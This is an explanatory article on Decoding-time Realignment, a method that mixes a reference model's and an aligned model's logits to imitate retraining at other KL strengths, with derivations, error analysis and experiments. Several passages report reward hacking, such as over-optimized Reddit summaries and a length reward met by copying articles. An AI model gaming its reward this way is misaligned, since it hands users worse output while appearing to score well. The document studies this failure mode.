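# Decoding-time Realignment (DeRa): changing the strength of KL regularization without retraining

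## The KL penalty in preference training and the problem of setting its strength

Decoding-time Realignment (DeRa) generates text from a language model as though its developers had trained it more or less strongly on human preferences than they did. For each possible next word, it mixes the scores from two versions of the model, one from before preference training and one from after. Liu, Guo and colleagues, all staff or interns at Google DeepMind or Google Research, introduced it in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. DeRa imitates changing a single training setting, a number written β. Without such a method, developers have to retrain the model for every value of β they want to try.

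### From next-token scores to preference training

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. From the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, giving a token with logit $h_i$ the probability $\exp(h_i)/\sum_j \exp(h_j)$. A sampling program draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

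Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on demonstrations of good responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) to produce the reference model, π_sft. Preference training comes next. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model r(x,y) to their choices. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. They then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), to adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. The result is the aligned model.

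### The objective and its optimum

Developers do not maximize the reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here p is the distribution of prompts, π is the model in training, and the first term is the average reward of its responses. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

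$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{sft}})=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y|x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as π gives more probability to responses that are improbable under the reference model. The weight β, the KL strength, sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a larger β keeps the aligned model closer to the reference. The divergence is a sum over whole responses, but Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that it equals the expected total of the divergences at each token, which lets a training program apply the penalty token by token.

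If π may be any distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*_\beta(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y'|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big)$$

This is because the objective for a single prompt equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*.

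The optimum multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β) and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives a 10% chance to a response with reward 1 and a 90% chance to one with reward 0. The optimum raises the first response's probability to 11% with β = 10, 23% with β = 1, 45% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. Only the ratio of reward to β matters here, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward.

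Z(x) is hard to compute because it sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 responses of exactly 100 tokens, too many for any computer to add up. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that even estimating the sum takes a lot of computation. RLHF avoids the sum by training the model step by step. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, the model samples responses, receives the reward together with the KL penalty, and updates towards an optimum that is never computed explicitly.

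Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the sum by algebra. Solving the closed form for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on this difference, so DPO can fit the language model directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. DeRa starts from the same rearranged equation but uses it for a different purpose.

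### Too much penalty and too little

When β is too large, the aligned model barely differs from the reference model and learns little from the preference data. A β that is too small can lead to reward hacking, where the model scores well on the training reward while the quality that the reward stands for gets worse. A reward model is only an estimate fitted to a limited range of responses, so strong optimization tends to exploit its errors.

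Preference training for language models has included a KL penalty almost from the start. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used one, with β either held constant or adjusted during training to keep the divergence at a chosen level. The best-known demonstration of the problems the penalty is meant to prevent is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They gave two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

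To find out how far they could optimize against a reward model, they trained a series of models against an early version of it at a range of β values, then asked human labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, the labelers' preferences fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human judgment. A summary from one over-optimized model, for a post about a broken fridge, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Other summaries from the same model repeat the phrase about a compromise and close with a misspelled plea for help. They still convey the rough gist of the posts, but they follow a template that the reward model scored highly and labelers disliked.

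### No value of β suits every case

Recent sweeps have found very different best values of β. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 models for creative writing with an online form of DPO, which collects new preference pairs from the model as it trains. Across the five values they tried, peak quality, measured as an Elo rating from a separate judge model, rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1122 at β = 0.002, the smallest value tested, though not steadily. These ratings come from a model trained on Reddit votes, not from human readers. High ratings can also hide a loss of variety. In one of the study's main runs, 94% of the outputs at the highest-rated point opened with the same line.

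In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), by contrast, a larger β worked better. The model judged its own completions to create the preference pairs, and DPO at the customary β = 0.1 solved 5.06% of problems on the first attempt. The best configuration, at β = 5, solved 13.56%, still below plain supervised fine-tuning. The paper attributes the benefit of a large β to noise in the preference pairs, which makes it safer to learn little from them. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the middle of three values, 0.03, did best. The three papers differ in tasks, data and training recipes, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but they suggest that developers are unlikely to find a default they can simply copy.

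In DPO, β affects the size of the training updates as well as the strength of the penalty. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β multiplies the gradient, which determines how far each update moves the model. At the first step, the gradient with respect to the preference margin is −β/2, so halving β halves it. With a fixed learning rate, a very small β therefore leaves the model close to the reference, although the objective implies that a small β should let it move further away. In a sweep on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the final divergence was near zero at the smallest β, 0.83 per token at β = 0.002, and 0.54 at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov used plain stochastic gradient descent, which shows the effect most clearly. The adaptive optimizers common in practice partly hide it.

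This may be why some papers describe β backwards. *SP^2DPO* (2026), for instance, associates larger values with stronger updates and smaller ones with tighter anchoring to the reference. DeRa relies on the interpretation of β as the strength of the KL penalty, and its derivation assumes that the aligned model is the optimum for its β. A model whose DPO training stalled near its starting point does not satisfy that assumption, whatever β its developers chose.

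Other researchers question the use of one fixed penalty. *SP^2DPO* assigns a separate β to each preference pair, on the grounds that a critical safety violation and a minor point of style should not be weighted equally. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the penalty depend on whether the response is correct, to protect existing abilities without restraining all learning. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replace the penalty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They steer training towards flat regions, where small changes to the model barely alter the reward, because they expect the reward to be more accurate there. In their experiments, this beat a KL penalty on preference and mathematics tasks. They also note that the developers of GLM-4.5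 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks whose answers a rule can check, because it slows training and may not improve results.

The case for dropping the KL penalty is weaker when a learned reward model does the scoring, because reward hacking is then a larger danger. Dropping the penalty also leaves the objective with a degenerate optimum. As *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes, the best possible model then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. DeRa's formula will run on any pair of models from before and after training, but if the training had no KL penalty, there is no β to rescale.

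### Why a sweep is expensive

To choose β, developers usually train several models at different values and compare them. Each value needs a complete preference-training run, and in RLHF each run uses several large models at once and generates new text throughout. Stiennon and colleagues reported about 320 GPU-days for one reinforcement learning run on a model of 6.7 billion parameters. At that rate, a sweep over six values would take 1,920 GPU-days, not counting evaluation.

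DPO runs use less compute, but their training curves don't show which KL strength works best. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose divergence from the reference model differed several-fold, so developers still have to sample from each trained model and judge its outputs. DeRa lets them try different strengths during sampling, using the reference model and a single aligned model.

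### Earlier methods that combine models at decoding time

DeRa was not the first method to get the effect of training by combining the outputs of existing models. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, proposed emulated fine-tuning, which transfers the effect of fine-tuning from one model size to another. To imitate a fine-tuned model of 70 billion parameters, it takes the log-probabilities of the untuned 70-billion model and adds the difference between a tuned and an untuned model of 7 billion:

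$$\log\pi^{70\mathrm{B}}_{\mathrm{base}}+\big(\log\pi^{7\mathrm{B}}_{\mathrm{tuned}}-\log\pi^{7\mathrm{B}}_{\mathrm{base}}\big)$$

followed by rescaling at each token. The justification is the same closed form as above: any fine-tuned model is the optimum of a KL-regularized problem for some reward, and the difference in brackets recovers that reward. By varying the two sizes separately, the researchers found that larger pre-training mostly improved factual accuracy and larger-scale fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness.

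Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested the same arithmetic as a practical substitute for fine-tuning and called it proxy-tuning. With a pair of 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models as the proxy, the method closed 88% of the gap between an untuned 70-billion-parameter model and its directly tuned version, averaged over five evaluations. It did less well on grade-school arithmetic problems, where the proxy-tuned model scored 32.0% and the directly tuned one 51.8%. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) later applied the technique to Llama 3.1 at the level of bytes instead of tokens, and the combination beat both the untuned large model and the small tuned one.

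Proxy-tuning can also multiply the difference between the two small models' logits by a factor α. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raising α made answers steadily more truthful, but their informativeness peaked at α = 0.4 and then declined as the model refused more questions. If the large untuned model and the small untuned model are the same, proxy-tuning with this multiplier becomes DeRa's mixture of reference and aligned logits, with α as the mixing weight λ.

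Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, however, have a different aim from DeRa. They transfer fine-tuning from one model size to another, and in proxy-tuning the user adjusts α until the output looks right. DeRa varies the strength of a single fine-tuning on one model at one size. Liu and colleagues also relate the mixing weight to the training objective. A weight of λ corresponds to training at KL strength β/λ, so developers can check DeRa's output against a model trained at that strength.

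## How DeRa imitates other KL strengths, and why the result is approximate

### The exact result for whole responses

DeRa's derivation starts from the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalised objective. To find the optimum at another strength, replace β with β/λ, where λ is the mixing weight. Dividing the reward by β/λ is the same as multiplying r/β by λ, so the new optimum is

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y|x)\,\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]^{\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y'|x)\,\big[\exp(r(x,y')/\beta)\big]^{\lambda}}$$

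If the aligned model is the optimum at strength β, the rearranged equation behind DPO replaces the unknown reward with a ratio of the two models' probabilities:

$$\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)=Z(x)\,\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y|x)}$$

Substituting this into the first formula puts the unknown Z(x), raised to the power λ, in the numerator and in every term of the sum below it. Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels:

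$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y|x)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi^*_\beta(y|x)^{\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y'|x)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi^*_\beta(y'|x)^{\lambda}}$$

This exact realigned model is a geometric mixture of the reference model and one aligned model. To compute it, we raise the two models' distributions to powers that sum to 1, multiply them and rescale the result. These two models therefore determine the optimum at every other KL strength.

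The earlier example of two responses, with reference probabilities of 10% and 90%, confirms this. At β = 1, the first response's optimal probability was 23.2%. With λ = 2, the mixture's weights are 0.232²/0.1 ≈ 0.538 and 0.768²/0.9 ≈ 0.655. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the first response a probability of 45%, which matches the optimum at β = 0.5.

At λ = 0, the imitated strength β/λ is infinite and the mixture is the reference model. At λ = 1, the strength is β and the mixture is the aligned model, though the text of the DeRa paper mistakenly gives this strength as 1. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two models, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond the aligned model. Above 1, the exponent 1−λ is negative, so the formula divides by a power of the reference probability and gives more weight to the responses whose probability rose most during preference training.

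Liu and colleagues extend the formula to several rewards. They train one aligned model for each reward, raise each model's probabilities to its own power λ_i, and raise the reference model's probabilities to the power of 1 minus the sum of the λ_i. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops this kind of combination into a method called multi-objective decoding and treats DeRa's mixture as a special case.

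### Mixing one token at a time

The sum in the denominator still runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute the exact mixture for a real model. DeRa instead applies the same formula to each next token. Write s for the response so far, a for a candidate next token, and π_al for the trained aligned model. DeRa's per-token approximation is

$$\hat\pi(a|x,s)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(a|x,s)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\mathrm{al}}(a|x,s)^{\lambda}}{Z_\lambda(x,s)}$$

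Here Z_λ(x,s) is the sum of the numerator over the vocabulary, which a computer can add up almost instantly.

Proposition 1 of the DeRa paper simplifies this further. If the two models' logits are h_sft and h_al, the approximation equals

$$\hat\pi(\cdot|x,s)=\mathrm{softmax}\big[\lambda\,h_{\mathrm{al}}+(1-\lambda)\,h_{\mathrm{sft}}\big]$$

The proof takes a few lines. Softmax gives token i the probability exp(h_i)/C, where C is the same for every token. Raising the reference probability to the power 1−λ, raising the aligned probability to the power λ and multiplying them gives

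$$\frac{\exp\big(\lambda h_{\mathrm{al},i}+(1-\lambda)h_{\mathrm{sft},i}\big)}{C_{\mathrm{al}}^{\lambda}\,C_{\mathrm{sft}}^{1-\lambda}}$$

The denominator doesn't depend on i, so it drops out when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, leaving the softmax of the mixed logits.

DeRa samples as usual, except that at every step it runs both models and mixes their logits with weights λ and 1−λ before applying softmax. It then appends the sampled token to both models' contexts. The reference can be a model that has only been pre-trained, but β/λ can be interpreted as a KL strength only if the reference is the same model used in the training penalty.

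Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under the reference model and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) under the aligned model. At λ = 0.5, each token's weight is the square root of the product of its two probabilities, which gives 0.316, 0.300 and 0.316. Rescaled to sum to 1, these are about (0.34, 0.32, 0.34). At λ = 2, the weight is the aligned probability squared, divided by the reference probability, which gives 0.08, 0.30 and 1.25, or about (0.05, 0.18, 0.77) after rescaling. The middle token has probability 0.30 under both models, but it falls to 0.18 at λ = 2 because the third token's weight grows so much. At λ = 10, the third token would have a probability above 99.9%.

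### What the per-token version leaves out

Mixing whole responses and mixing next tokens generally give different distributions. Under the exact realigned model, the probability of the next token a depends on the total weight of all complete responses that begin with s followed by a. The weight of each one splits into a part for a and a part for the rest of the response, c. Adding up over every possible c gives

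$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(a|x,s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(a|x,s)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\mathrm{al}}(a|x,s)^{\lambda}\times F_\lambda(a)$$

$$F_\lambda(a)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(\cdot|x,s,a)}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{al}}(c|x,s,a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(c|x,s,a)}\right)^{\lambda}\right]$$

DeRa omits only the factor F. To compute F, take the ratio of the aligned model's probability for the rest of the response to the reference model's, raise it to the power λ, and average the result under the reference model. F follows by algebra from the exact formula, taking the aligned model as the optimum at β, and is not a finding of the DeRa paper.

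At λ = 0, F is 1 because every term in the average is 1. At λ = 1, F is also 1 because the average adds up the aligned model's probabilities for all continuations, which sum to 1. DeRa is therefore exact at both values. By Jensen's inequality, F is at most 1 for λ between 0 and 1 and at least 1 for λ above 1, because the ratio inside the brackets averages 1 and the curve u^λ is concave in the first range and convex in the second. DeRa is also exact at any step where F has the same value for every candidate token, because rescaling cancels it.

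*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the optimal model gives a partial response a probability proportional to its reference probability times the average of exp(reward/β) over its continuations. The exact model at strength β/λ therefore raises exp(reward/β) to the power λ for each continuation and then averages the results. DeRa starts from next-token probabilities in which the averaging has already happened, so it raises the average to the power λ, without information about how the rewards vary across continuations.

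The same gap arises with a single model. Low-temperature sampling sharpens each next-token distribution by raising it to a power above 1. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this is not equivalent to raising the probabilities of whole responses to that power, and call the belief that it is a common misconception. Compared with the per-token version, the whole-response version favors tokens that lead to a few highly probable continuations over tokens that lead to many improbable ones. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) writes the exact next-token probability for the whole-response version as the low-temperature probability times a correction for the expected likelihood of future completions. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) points out that the two versions agree only when this correction is the same for every possible next token.

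Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, measure the single-model gap for any pair of candidate tokens. It depends on the Rényi entropy of what follows each token, a measure of how spread out the continuations are. For DeRa's two models the corresponding quantity is the Rényi divergence, written D_λ, which measures how far apart the aligned and reference models are on the rest of the response:

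$$F_\lambda(a)=\exp\big((\lambda-1)\,D_\lambda(\pi_{\mathrm{al}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{sft}})\big)$$

Here both distributions are over continuations after a. The divergence is never negative, so the formula gives the same signs as Jensen's inequality. It also shows that, when extrapolating, DeRa gives too little probability to the tokens after which preference training changed the model most, and when interpolating, it gives them too much.

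Tomihari and Sato also show that, in the single-model case, no rule that adjusts only the current next-token distribution can match the whole-response version in general, because the exact probabilities require sums over every possible continuation. The same obstacle applies to DeRa's mixture, and a better formula for combining the two sets of logits would not remove it.

### A worked example of the gap

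Suppose the reference model starts its response with A or B, with probability 0.5 each. After A, it continues with a1 or a2 equally often, while B has only one continuation. Let exp(reward/β) be 9 for A-a1, 1 for A-a2 and 5 for B. So A leads to either an excellent or a poor response, while B always leads to a fairly good one.

The average of exp(reward/β) is 5 after either opening, so the aligned model also starts with A half the time. Since both models give A and B equal probabilities, DeRa does the same at every λ. The exact mixture doesn't:

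| Mixing weight λ | Omitted factor for A | Exact probability of A | DeRa's probability of A | Exact probability of A-a1 | DeRa's probability of A-a1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 178.5 | 0.994 | 0.50 | 0.994 | 0.50 |

The omitted factor for B is always 1, because B has a single continuation. After A, DeRa's choice between a1 and a2 matches the exact mixture, since nothing follows that token, so the error comes entirely from the first token. A model trained with a very weak penalty would almost always start with A, because it would also have learned to continue with a1. DeRa continues A with a1 just as reliably, but it still starts with B half the time, however large λ becomes.

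In this example, the gap is much smaller for interpolation, at under three percentage points when λ = 0.5. This is partly because an interpolating λ lies between 0 and 1, where the approximation is exact, whereas a λ above 1 has no exact setting beyond it to limit the error. The example exaggerates the problem because DeRa treats its two openings identically. In real models, the next-token probabilities usually carry some information about which opening is better.

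### Evidence from GPT-2, and sampling closer to the exact mixture

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the gap in a real language model. They gave GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI model, two prompts: "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two distributions should favor people who are both physicists and authors. They generated 200 completions and scored each in two ways, by multiplying the two distributions and rescaling at every token, and by multiplying the two probabilities of the whole string. They compared both scores with the completion's probability after a third prompt, which asked for a favorite physicist and author.

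The whole-string scores correlated with the third prompt at 0.958, while the per-token scores correlated at 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Per-token multiplication gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The word "a" is a likely next token after either prompt, so per-token multiplication gives it a high probability immediately, even though the full phrase is a poor answer to both.

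This is good evidence that the omitted factor can matter, but it doesn't measure DeRa's error. Chan and colleagues multiplied the distributions from two prompts, not those of a reference and an aligned model. Distributions for the rest of a response probably differ more between two questions than they do before and after preference training on a single prompt. Chan and colleagues also picked the 200 completions by searching for high per-token scores, which narrows the range of those scores and may have lowered the correlation.

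To get closer to the whole-string distribution, Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, a method that grows many partial responses, called particles, in parallel. Applied to DeRa's mixture, the method would extend each particle with a token from the per-token mixture and multiply the particle's weight by the sum Z_λ(x,s), which DeRa already computes for rescaling. When the weights became too uneven, it would draw a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to their weights, so high-weight particles would tend to be copied and low-weight ones dropped. Multiplying DeRa's probability for a finished response by the product of these sums gives the response's probability under the exact mixture, up to a constant factor.

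In the worked example at λ = 2, half the particles start with A. At the second token, the weight of each of these particles rises from 1 to 1.64, while the particles that started with B keep a weight of 1. Resampling by weight then raises the share of A to about 62%, which matches the exact value.

The method converges to the exact mixture as the number of particles goes to infinity, and in tests by Chan and colleagues the approximation stopped improving noticeably at around 10 to 25 particles. Better sampling sometimes improved the answers too. When they combined two prompts for the Phi-4 model on a word-sorting task, accuracy was 26.2% with per-token multiplication and 28.5% with ten particles. Running time also increased. For Llama 3.1 8B writing structured JSON documents, a single model took 0.33 seconds per instance, per-token mixing 1.93 seconds, ten particles 4.62 seconds and 75 particles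 19.54 seconds.

The correction also becomes harder as the per-token approximation gets worse. Chan and colleagues cite a result that plain importance sampling, which weights finished samples without resampling during generation, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the sampling distribution. Resampling during generation helps, but a large λ can still leave almost all the weight on a few particles.

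Shi and colleagues acknowledge that multi-objective decoding has the same weakness, because choosing token by token from a distribution over whole responses may lower performance. Karan and Du avoid it in the single-model case by repeatedly regenerating a response from a random position onward. They use the whole-sequence probabilities of the old and new versions to accept or reject the new one. This can converge to the right distribution, but it generates much more text than it keeps.

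### Whether training reached the optimum

Even perfect sampling from the geometric mixture would give the optimum at β/λ only if the aligned model were the optimum at β. A trained network never quite reaches that optimum, because it has a limited number of parameters and is trained on a finite set of prompts for only as long as its developers choose.

Interpolation shrinks these errors from the original training run and extrapolation magnifies them, because the mixture raises each error to the power λ. Suppose training left a response 1.2 times as probable as it should be, relative to the others. Before rescaling, the response is about 1.1 times as probable as it should be at λ = 0.5, and 6.2 times at λ = 10. These errors occur in addition to the per-token error and would remain even with unlimited particles.

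Any aligned model is the exact optimum for some reward, namely β log(π_al/π_sft), a fact that emulated fine-tuning also relies on. DeRa changes the KL strength for this implied reward, while a model retrained at β/λ is optimized for the reward its developers specified, which can differ. In the simplest case, a training run at strength β stops early at the optimum for 2β. DeRa still works, but the KL strength is always twice the nominal value, so a λ of 2 gives β rather than β/2. At best, a DPO run that stalled near its starting point would have its KL strength misstated in this way.

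Shi and colleagues show that the whole-response mixture falls short of the best possible value of the objective by at most 2·exp(C)·L. Here L is the largest error in the log-probability of any response under any of the trained models, and C is a limit on how far the reference model diverges from those models and from their true optima. The bound covers DeRa for λ between 0 and 1 if the reference model is counted as one of the models, with a reward of zero.

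The bound is useful mainly for models that stay close to the reference. L is measured over whole responses, so an error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 5 over 500 tokens. The constant exp(C) is about 22,000 when C is 10. Shi and colleagues argue that C stays small in practice because the penalty and early stopping keep the models close to the reference, but the bound does not cover extrapolation or the per-token error.

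A retrained model is also an imperfect reference, because its training doesn't reach the exact optimum either. The difference between DeRa and a retrained model combines DeRa's per-token error, the errors from the original training run, which DeRa magnifies or reduces, and the errors from the retraining run.

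## How closely DeRa matches retrained models, and how it is used to choose β

Liu and colleagues expect DeRa and a retrained model to perform similarly at each KL strength, so a strength that works well with DeRa should also be a good one to train at. DeRa can therefore help choose β without reproducing the retrained model exactly.

### The tuning procedure

1. Train one aligned model at some strength β and keep the reference model it started from.
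2. Choose several values of λ. For each one, use DeRa to generate responses to the same validation prompts.
3. Score the responses by a measure other than the training reward, such as human ratings, a judge model or a benchmark.
4. Train a new model at β/λ for the best λ. If λ = 1 comes out best, the first model is already the right one.
5. Compare the new model with the first, to confirm the improvement.

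An ordinary sweep over six values of β takes six training runs. DeRa takes one, plus a second to confirm the choice, which saves two thirds of the training. At Stiennon and colleagues' rate of 320 GPU-days per run, the total falls from 1,920 GPU-days to 640. With only three candidate values, DeRa saves one run in three. Generating the validation responses also takes compute, but a thousand or so short responses per value of λ take little compared with a training run. The second run also produces a single model that developers can deploy with the usual amount of compute, whereas DeRa runs two models.

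### A toy test with a known reward

Liu and colleagues first tested DeRa with a reward they wrote themselves. They fine-tuned T5-small, a 2019 Google model with about 60 million parameters, to summarize news articles from the XSum dataset, then trained it with PPO at β = 0.1. The reward was 0 for a summary of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for any other length. For comparison, they retrained the model at other KL strengths.

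As λ increased, the average reward rose by similar amounts for DeRa and the retrained models, and their summaries had similar length distributions. But a model can earn this reward without summarizing, by copying the article and stopping after 45 tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore used PaLM 2, a much larger Google model, to compare the summaries with those of the reference model. The win rates of both DeRa and the retrained models fell as the length reward rose.

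DeRa therefore reproduced the reward hacking along with the higher reward. Developers would have chosen the largest λ if they had looked only at the reward, but would have stayed closer to the reference model if they had also checked summary quality. This test is easy, though, because length is a very simple property of a text.

### Summarizing Reddit posts

The main experiment used the Reddit posts from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Liu and colleagues trained T5-Large (about 770 million parameters) against a reward model of the same size, using a basic policy gradient method at β = 0.1. They ran DeRa at six values of λ from 0.5 to 10, which correspond to KL strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained separate models at these strengths for comparison. PaLM 2 then judged pairs of summaries for 1,000 test posts. The order within each pair was randomized because judge models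 can be biased toward the first answer.

Both DeRa and retraining showed that β = 0.1 was too strong a penalty. PaLM 2 preferred summaries generated with λ above 1 to those of the original aligned model, and models trained with a weaker penalty also beat that model. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DPO, the same β was too weak, and a λ below 1 did better. In both experiments, a DeRa sweep correctly indicated whether to raise or lower β.

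The paper shows this agreement in plots and gives no overall figure for the error. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the test can reveal a trend but can't reliably distinguish neighboring values of λ. PaLM 2 also judged both sets of summaries. If its judgments differ from those of human readers, the results for DeRa and the retrained models could both favor a β that people would not choose.

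A second measure, pairwise accuracy, was less favorable. It uses pairs of existing summaries in which people preferred one to the other, and is how often the model gives the preferred summary the higher log-probability. The log-probability is averaged over each summary's tokens so that length doesn't matter.

DeRa and the retrained models had similar pairwise accuracy at small λ, but the difference grew as λ increased. Liu and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation, where the per-token approximation becomes poor because of the factor it omits.

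The two results are compatible because win rate measures the overall quality of the text a model generates, while pairwise accuracy depends directly on the probabilities the model assigns to given texts. Two models can write equally good summaries while assigning quite different probabilities to the same text. Win rate is the more relevant measure for choosing β, but it does not show that DeRa samples from the same distribution as a retrained model.

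### Choosing a strength for Zephyr-7b

The experiment closest to real use involved Zephyr-7b, an open chat model based on Mistral-7b. Its developers had trained it with DPO at β = 0.1 and released the versions from before and after that training, so Liu and colleagues could begin their sweep without training anything. They sampled answers at eleven values of λ from 0 to 2 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions in eight subject areas, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10.

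The MT-Bench score was roughly at its highest at λ = 1, so it alone gave no reason to change β, but it was still close to that peak at around λ = 0.5. Liu and colleagues reasoned that the stronger penalty might therefore be better, because preference training tends to damage mathematical ability and a model closer to the reference should keep more of it. They trained one new model at β = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and tested it on MT-Bench and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard, including GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and TruthfulQA.

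| Model | MT-Bench | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | shown only in a plot | 36.47 | 43.58 | 59.78 |
| Original aligned model, β = 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.74 | 57.45 | 59.23 |
| Retrained model, β = 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.02 | 54.72 | 61.55 |

The original preference training had lowered the model's GSM8K score by almost two thirds. The retrained model recovered 73% of that loss and kept 80% of the gain on TruthfulQA, while its MT-Bench score fell by 0.14. Its higher average comes entirely from GSM8K, as the other five scores fell slightly overall.

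This is the clearest case of DeRa's practical use. A sweep that took little compute narrowed the choice to one new value, and a single training run produced a model that many developers would prefer to the original. The case is weaker evidence of DeRa's accuracy. The sweep predicted that chat quality would barely drop at λ = 0.5, and the retrained model confirmed this at the one strength tested. But the GSM8K scores come from the three trained models in the table, not from DeRa samples. The expectation that mathematics would improve came from general experience with preference training, and a DeRa sweep on GSM8K would have tested it before anyone trained a new model.

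### An illustration with hallucinations

Liu and colleagues also applied DeRa to a version of PaLM 2 that rewrites a list of arguments for and against a proposal as prose. The model must not add arguments of its own, so they trained it at β = 0.1 with a reward model that detects such additions. They then tried eight values of λ from 0.011 to 10.

The paper gives one example, about forgiving student debt. At λ = 0.011, the response claims that the debt weighs most on low-income borrowers, which was not among the arguments it was given. At λ = 2, it keeps to the given arguments. At λ = 5, it copies them word for word and inserts stray characters. The example shows the kind of change λ can produce, but without hallucination rates or a retrained model for comparison, it is weak evidence of how well DeRa works on this task.

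### A later comparison on Qwen2.5

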